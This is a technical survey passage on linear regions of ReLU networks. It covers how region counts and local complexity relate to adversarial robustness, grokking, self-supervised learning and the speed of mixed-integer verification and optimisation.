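Ordinary training quadrupled the number of boundary pieces while the total number of linear pieces fell, so the two counts measure different things. The number of boundary pieces also peaked later in training than the total.

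In the spiral experiment, the more robust and accurate networks had fewer boundary pieces and also fewer linear pieces overall. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training reduced the boundary pieces by 31% and the total by 35%, so the experiment doesn't show that boundary pieces are the better predictor. On an easier task with nine clusters, noise lowered the average number of boundary pieces from 43 to 41 and raised the total from 190 to 216. The change in boundary pieces was smaller than the variation between runs, and all the trained networks had 100% accuracy.

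Piwek and colleagues acknowledge that the count ignores the length and arrangement of the pieces, so a tiny kink in the boundary adds as much to the count as a long detour. The amount of computation also grows too quickly with the number of inputs and layers for the method to be used on large networks.

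## Regions near the data: robustness, delayed generalisation and verification

Most of a network's input space contains no real data, so some researchers study only the region boundaries near the data. If boundaries are dense there, a small change to an input switches many neurons on or off, which might make the network more vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

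As in Wei and colleagues' method, the distance from an input to a neuron's boundary is the absolute value of the neuron's pre-activation divided by the length of its gradient. The smallest of these distances over all neurons is the exact distance to the nearest boundary, because no neuron switches before that point.

Hanin and Rolnick prove that in a random network with n neurons, the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary is at least a constant divided by n. They also measured this distance in networks trained on MNIST, at 10,000 random points whose pixels had the same means and variances as the training images. It stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n throughout training, and real training and test images gave similar results. For a network with 192 neurons, this is between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by 1% of its range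 moves the input by 0.01, which is farther than the average distance to a boundary.

The distance to the nearest region boundary rose early in training and then fell. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that regions grow while a network learns simple patterns, then shrink as it fits individual examples.

Hanin and Rolnick also suggest that the typical distance to a region boundary gives a rough lower limit on the distance to an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. Their reasoning is that two inputs closer together than this probably lie in the same linear region and so are unlikely to receive different labels.

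A decision boundary can run through the middle of a linear region. With a threshold of 1/2, the tent function changes its label at x = 1/4. The input 0.26 is only 0.01 from that change, while the nearest kink is 0.24 away, at x = 1/2. A kink can also be much closer than the decision boundary. The function x + s(x)/(100·2²⁰) has over a million linear pieces between 0 and 1. At x = 0.1 the nearest kink is less than a millionth away, but the label changes only at x = 1/2.

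The output f is affine within the region containing x, so the distance from x to the nearest point where that affine function reaches the threshold is |f(x) − threshold| / ‖∇f(x)‖. The label cannot change within the smaller of this distance and the distance to the region boundary. For the tent at 0.26, this guaranteed distance is 0.01, which is also the true distance to a label change. For the function with a million pieces, it is less than a millionth, although the true distance is 0.4. Small regions therefore make the guarantee weak even when the classifier is robust.

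### Local complexity

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure how densely region boundaries fill the space around the data. For fixed weights, almost no input lies exactly on a boundary, so the density at a single point would be zero almost everywhere. They therefore blur the boundaries by adding independent Gaussian noise, with a small standard deviation σ, to every bias. The density at x is the expected amount of boundary in a tiny ball around x, divided by the volume of the ball. The amount of boundary is a number of kinks for one-dimensional inputs and a length for two-dimensional inputs. Local complexity (LC) is the average of this density over the data.

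They prove that it equals a sum over all the neurons,

LC = Σ E[ ‖∇s(x)‖ · p(−s(x)) · 1(x) ],

where s(x) is the neuron's weighted input without its bias and p is the probability density of its noisy bias. The terms, including the factor 1(x) that leaves out neurons with no active path to the output, are the same as in Hanin and Rolnick's formula for the expected number of kinks. But here the randomness is a small disturbance around the trained biases, and the inputs come from the data. A neuron contributes most if its pre-activation is steep and close to zero at typical inputs.

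With σ = 0.05, the kink of the tent's second neuron, ReLU(x − 1/2), has a density of 7.98 per unit of length at x = 0.5, 1.08 at x = 0.6 and 0.003 at x = 0.7. If the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this neuron adds about 1 to the local complexity. The first neuron adds 1/2 because its kink is at the edge of the data, so half of the blurred kink falls outside. If all the data lie near 0.9, the local complexity is practically zero, although the function has not changed.

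Local complexity also depends on how the weights represent the function. Doubling the second neuron's incoming weight and bias and halving its output weight leaves the tent and its boundaries unchanged. But noise of the same size now moves the kink only half as far, so local complexity at x = 0.6 drops from 1.08 to 0.005.

### From few boundaries to gentle slopes

Patel and Montúfar connect local complexity to robustness through total variation (TV), which they define as the average length of the output's gradient over the data. Their bound can be written as

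TV ≤ C/(L·c) · (LC + corrections).

Here C is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can stretch a change in any layer's outputs, L is the number of layers, and c depends on the noise. The proof has three steps:

1. By the chain rule, the output's gradient is at most C times the sum of the gradient lengths of all neurons in any one layer.
2. Averaging this over the L layers limits the total variation to C/L times the sum of the average gradient lengths of all the neurons.
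3. Local complexity is nearly the same sum, but it multiplies each gradient by the bias density. If a neuron's pre-activation is close enough to zero, this density is at least c. The corrections cover neurons that are far from switching and neurons with no active path to the output.

Low local complexity doesn't guarantee gentle slopes, because the correction for neurons far from switching can make the bound useless. For example, the function 1,000·ReLU(x + 10) − 10,000 has a slope of 1,000 for inputs between 0 and 1, but its local complexity on those inputs is practically zero because its only kink is at −10.

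Gentle slopes don't guarantee robustness either, except in a simple case. For a network with one input, Patel and Montúfar prove that a point whose output exceeds the threshold by more than γ has no adversarial example within a distance ε if

TV ≤ γ · (the lowest density of the data within ε of the point).

With one input dimension, the output must drop by the whole margin γ before the label changes, and that drop adds to the total variation. With many dimensions, a narrow, steep channel can lead to another label while taking up almost no volume, so it barely affects an average over the data. The theorems also do not bound the generalisation gap, which Patel and Montúfar leave for future work.

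### Low-dimensional features and small weights

Local complexity is also linked to the features a network learns. Near a given input, a layer's pre-activations may vary in fewer directions than the input does. Patel and Montúfar call the average number of these directions the layer's local rank. For example, if a layer responds only to the thickness and slant of a digit, its local rank is 2, however many pixels the image has.

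Local complexity is at most a sum of the square roots of the layers' local ranks, multiplied by factors that depend on the network's size, its steepest gradient and the noise. Networks with low-dimensional features should therefore tend to have fewer boundaries near the data. A second bound limits an approximate version of the ranks in terms of local complexity.

On synthetic data, a network with four layers of 200 neurons learned a relationship between 100 inputs and two outputs. Over six runs, the correlation between local complexity and local rank was 0.85 in the second layer, 0.96 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. On MNIST, local rank changed in a more complicated way, but it fell at roughly the same time as a late drop in local complexity.

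Patel and Montúfar also state that local complexity is at most a constant times the L-th power of the representation cost, the smallest overall size of weights with which a network can compute a given function. Their proof supports a weaker claim, which uses the size of the network's actual weights instead. The difference matters because, as the rescaled tent shows, local complexity can change with the choice of weights even when the function, and therefore its representation cost, stays the same.

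The weaker claim still suggests why weight decay might make the boundaries less dense. In Patel and Montúfar's experiments, networks trained with stronger weight decay generally ended training with lower local complexity, and the late drop came sooner. A bound based on the strength of weight decay accounted for about 70% of the variation in final local complexity between runs.

### Boundaries that move away from the data

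Patel and Montúfar wanted to explain an earlier experimental finding. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked the number of regions in a small neighbourhood of each data point through very long training runs. They also call this number local complexity, but unlike Patel and Montúfar's measure, it uses the network's actual boundaries, without noise.

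The count of regions near the data fell at first, then rose, and then fell again long after the network had fitted its training data. In pictures of a plane through the input space, region boundaries crowded around the training points before the second fall and lay farther away after it. They became denser near the decision boundary and sparser around data points farther from it. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk call this movement region migration. A falling count near the data therefore doesn't imply that the network has fewer regions overall.

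They also measured adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still labels correctly after an attack. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the error, keeping the total change within a set limit. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that networks began to withstand this attack during the second fall, after accuracy on ordinary test images had levelled off. Humayun and colleagues named this "delayed robustness" and found it in many architectures and training settings.

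Region migration also accompanied grokking, in which a network improves on new data long after it has fitted its training data. Multiplying the random starting parameters by eight produced grokking in a ReLU network with four layers of 200 neurons. The same migration occurred in a transformer that learned modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The transformer's layers used the smooth GELU activation, so its region boundaries were only approximate.

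Patel and Montúfar repeated the robustness experiment on 1,000 MNIST images. When the starting weights were twice the He size, local complexity and total variation both fell late in training while adversarial accuracy rose, as their theory suggests. With standard He weights, local complexity again fell and adversarial accuracy rose, but total variation sometimes increased. They attribute the increase to a larger C, the factor by which later layers can stretch a change, so their bound still holds. In those runs, however, lower total variation cannot explain the greater robustness.

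A PGD attack can also miss adversarial examples that exist. It follows the gradient, so if a network is almost flat around an image, the attack has little to guide it, even when a misclassified input lies just beyond the flat area. A rise in adversarial accuracy under PGD may therefore overstate the gain in robustness. Only exact verification can establish with certainty that no adversarial example exists within the limit.

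### Networks trained without labels

A 2026 study extended the comparison to self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. The methods it covered alter an image in two random ways and train the network to give both versions a similar representation (the list of numbers it outputs). Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR and MoCo, also push the representations of different images apart, while self-distillation methods, such as SimSiam and BYOL, do not.

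Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared four self-supervised methods with three that use labels. They counted regions exactly on a plane through three images from different classes. On each dataset, all the methods used the same main network.

| Method | Labels | MNIST accuracy, % | MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy, % | Fashion-MNIST regions |
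|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 88.0 | 12,817 | 80.1 | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | yes | 85.3 | 7,365 | 82.0 | 41,413 |
| SupCon | yes | 85.6 | 11,349 | 80.7 | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | no | 83.5 | 4,297 | 75.7 | 8,080 |
| MoCo | no | 66.4 | 8,731 | 70.9 | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | no | 79.2 | 3,653 | 75.2 | 10,731 |
| BYOL | no | 67.7 | 3,730 | 76.4 | 20,946 |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised methods need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy. Their best evidence comes from MNIST, where the supervised method SupCon had about 7,200 regions when it reached 83.7% accuracy during training, while the self-supervised SimCLR had 4,297 at about 83.5%. But every self-supervised network in their table is less accurate than every network trained with labels. Across the seven methods, those with more regions tended to be more accurate (Kendall's τ was 0.52 on MNIST and 0.43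 on Fashion-MNIST). The counts also come from a single plane, and even the best MNIST network was well below the 95% to 98% accuracy that Hanin and Rolnick's networks reached.

The paper treats low region counts as desirable partly because earlier work linked them to robustness, but it did not test robustness. One of its experiments shows the danger of assuming that low counts are good. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a part of SimSiam that normally keeps the network from giving every image the same representation. After about 150 training steps, only 5% of the original regions were left, and the network went on to collapse. In this case, the sudden loss of regions was an earlier sign of failure than the usual one, a shrinking spread of the representations, which began to appear only around step 400.

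### The linear mapping number

To study grokking in networks with smooth activations, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, introduced the linear mapping number (LMN). It estimates how many different linear maps a network effectively uses on a set of samples. de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, describe the calculation:

1. Make a table with one row and one column for each sample. The entry for two samples comes from a squared correlation coefficient. It is close to 1 if they are strongly linearly related under the network and close to 0 if they are not. Entries on the diagonal are 1.
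2. Compute the table's eigenvalues and divide their absolute values by their total, which gives numbers λ₁, λ₂, … that add up to 1.
3. Calculate the entropy S = −Σ λᵢ·log₂ λᵢ. The linear mapping number is 2^S.

Suppose 100 samples fall evenly into four linear regions, and the table's entry for each pair of samples is 1 if they share a region and 0 otherwise. The table then has four eigenvalues of 25, which become 1/4 each when normalised. The entropy is 2 and the linear mapping number is 4, the same as the number of regions. With two regions of 90 and 10 samples, the linear mapping number is only 1.38. A region with few samples therefore adds little to this number, whereas every region has equal weight in an ordinary count.

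Liu and colleagues tracked the linear mapping number while networks learned modular arithmetic, operations on permutations, and XOR (whether an odd number of inputs are 1). They attribute grokking to the network first memorising its examples with a complicated function and later compressing it into a simpler one. During the compression phase, this number had a roughly linear relationship with the test loss, while the overall size of the weights, a more common measure of complexity, had a complicated nonlinear one.

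The XOR networks also switched between two solutions that both worked on new data, and the switch did not show in the size of the weights. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher, 2026) describes the pattern in the linear mapping number as a double descent, with two almost equally good solutions. Solutions that generalised well could therefore differ in complexity, even on this small task.

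### Does a falling count cause late generalisation?

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk found that the second fall in local complexity starts before test accuracy rises, so the fall could contribute to the rise. But some third change in the network could also cause both.

Comparing runs that generalise with runs that do not gives somewhat stronger evidence. *Less is More* (2025) trained a model on 10% to 50% of all the sums in addition modulo 197. The researchers used only the training data to estimate the local dimension of the model's internal representations, a quantity conceptually similar to local rank. This dimension rose at first in every run. It then fell markedly in the runs that grokked, but stayed mostly flat in the two runs with 10% and 15% of the sums, which did not generalise during the experiment. Such a fall could help forecast generalisation, because the researchers could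 not have distinguished these runs by accuracy on the training data.

However, late generalisation doesn't require boundaries to move. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it can occur in ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights. The model's output is θ·φ(x), where training changes the weights θ but not the features φ. The training error becomes small early, but the error on new data stays high for much longer before it also becomes small. If the features were the outputs of a fixed layer of ReLU neurons, every neuron would keep switching at the same place, and local complexity would stay constant while the model learned to generalise.

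Such a delay can arise because the training data leave some directions of θ unconstrained. Only the penalty acts in those directions, and each step multiplies the random starting values by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. If η and λ are both 0.01, halving the starting values takes about 6,900 steps.

In a deep network, slowly shrinking weights could both lower local complexity and improve generalisation, which would make the falling region count a side effect. But shrinking weights cannot fully explain delayed generalisation. De Mello Koch and Ghosh trained a transformer on division modulo 96 without weight decay, and it fitted its training data after about 5,000 steps but generalised only after about 100,000. They measured how much information the hidden layers kept about the inputs and did not count regions, so their experiment does not show whether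 the region boundaries moved.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) attributes delayed generalisation to a mismatch between the weights that give a low loss on the training data and those that give a low loss on the validation data, which are held out to check the network. Changing how the examples are divided between the two sets can change whether a late improvement is possible. A measure computed only around training points could miss such a change.

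Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk observed that robustness can also improve without late generalisation. The movement of boundaries is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking. To test for a causal effect in deep networks, researchers would have to hold the boundaries near the data in place during otherwise identical training. Wei and colleagues' penalty on large pre-activations comes closest to this, but it also changes the scale of the signals, and they did not study grokking.

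### Searching through the regions

The number of regions has a more direct effect when a computer has to search through them. Engineers sometimes replace a slow simulation with a trained ReLU network, then look for the input that gives the best output. Verification means proving that no input within a set distance of a given image receives a different label. Both problems can be written in the mixed-integer formulation that Serra and colleagues used to count regions, which has one on/off variable for each neuron.

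A solver typically fixes these variables one at a time and rules out whole groups of combinations when it can. Each combination that some input produces corresponds to an activation region, and in the worst case the solver has to examine every region. Verification only involves regions within the allowed distance, so their local density matters, not their total number. If no boundary crosses that area, the network is affine there and a single linear calculation settles the question. A neuron that never switches in the area needs no variable.

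Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, developed a way to remove regions from a network after training. They run a large sample of inputs through the network and make three kinds of change:

1. If a neuron is on for at most 10% of the samples, they lower its bias until it is always off and delete it, provided the shift is small enough.
2. If two neurons in a layer have almost perfectly correlated outputs and nearly always switch together, they merge them.
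3. If a neuron is on for at least 90% of the samples, they raise its bias until it is always on, so that the solver can treat it as affine.

Adjusting the next layer's biases after each change cancels the average error. In a small random network with two hidden layers, these steps reduced the number of regions from 107 to 75, then 65, then 44, while the output barely changed.

They first tested the method on a standard function of two inputs with several peaks and valleys, using networks with five layers of 25 neurons. They compared it with pruning, which removes the neurons with the smallest weights, and with training a smaller "student" network to imitate the original. "Regularised" networks were trained with a penalty on the absolute size of their weights. The table gives averages over five networks. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit to the test data.

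| Network | Regions | R² | Solving time, s | Solving time with tighter bounds, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,717 | 0.9997 | 146.5 | 49.3 |
| Region-reduced | 5,670 | 0.988 | 49.3 | 20.3 |
| Pruned | 5,154 | 0.864 | 31.7 | 10.0 |
| Student | 4,321 | 0.9994 | 20.6 | 5.9 |
| Original, regularised | 8,560 | 0.9998 | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| Region-reduced, regularised | 7,045 | 0.986 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| Pruned, regularised | 4,232 | 0.875 | 24.9 | 8.2 |
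| Student, regularised | 5,422 | 0.9995 | 20.0 | 4.1 |

The number of regions is a poor guide to solving time. Removing 16% of the regions from the unregularised networks made the solver three times as fast. This reduction took 2.7 seconds, whereas training a student took nearly 13 minutes. The original regularised networks had 27% more regions than the unregularised ones, yet the solver was 14 times as fast on them. Pruning the regularised networks halved their regions but more than doubled the solving time.

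The "tighter bounds" set a narrower range for each pre-activation, which helps the solver rule out combinations early. They made the solver three times as fast on the unregularised originals, the same gain as region reduction, without removing any regions. Plate and colleagues note that regularisation can also tighten these bounds and reduce the number of neurons that switch, which may explain why the regularised networks were so easy to search.

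The benefit was larger in a harder problem, in which networks with eight layers of 30 neurons modelled a biomass gasifier. The solver could not finish any of the five unregularised networks within two hours. After region reduction, it finished all five in an average of 154 seconds, including the time for the reduction. With regularised networks, it took only 19 seconds without region reduction.

The largest test was the design of a sustainable aviation fuel plant in 14 scenarios, using a model that contained three networks. Region reduction cut the solving time of the regularised networks by about 40% with one hidden layer and 50% with two, and the average cost of the resulting designs was within 1% of the reference. In two cases the solver found no valid design, probably because the predicted shares of all the fuel products must add up to one, and small errors in the reduced network can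 make that impossible.

Errors of this kind matter even more in verification. Plate and colleagues cite work by Pham and colleagues, who used pruned networks to speed up the search for adversarial examples. If the search finds one, running the original network on it once shows whether it fools that network too. But a proof that the pruned network has no adversarial example does not cover the original unless one can also bound the difference between the two networks' outputs.
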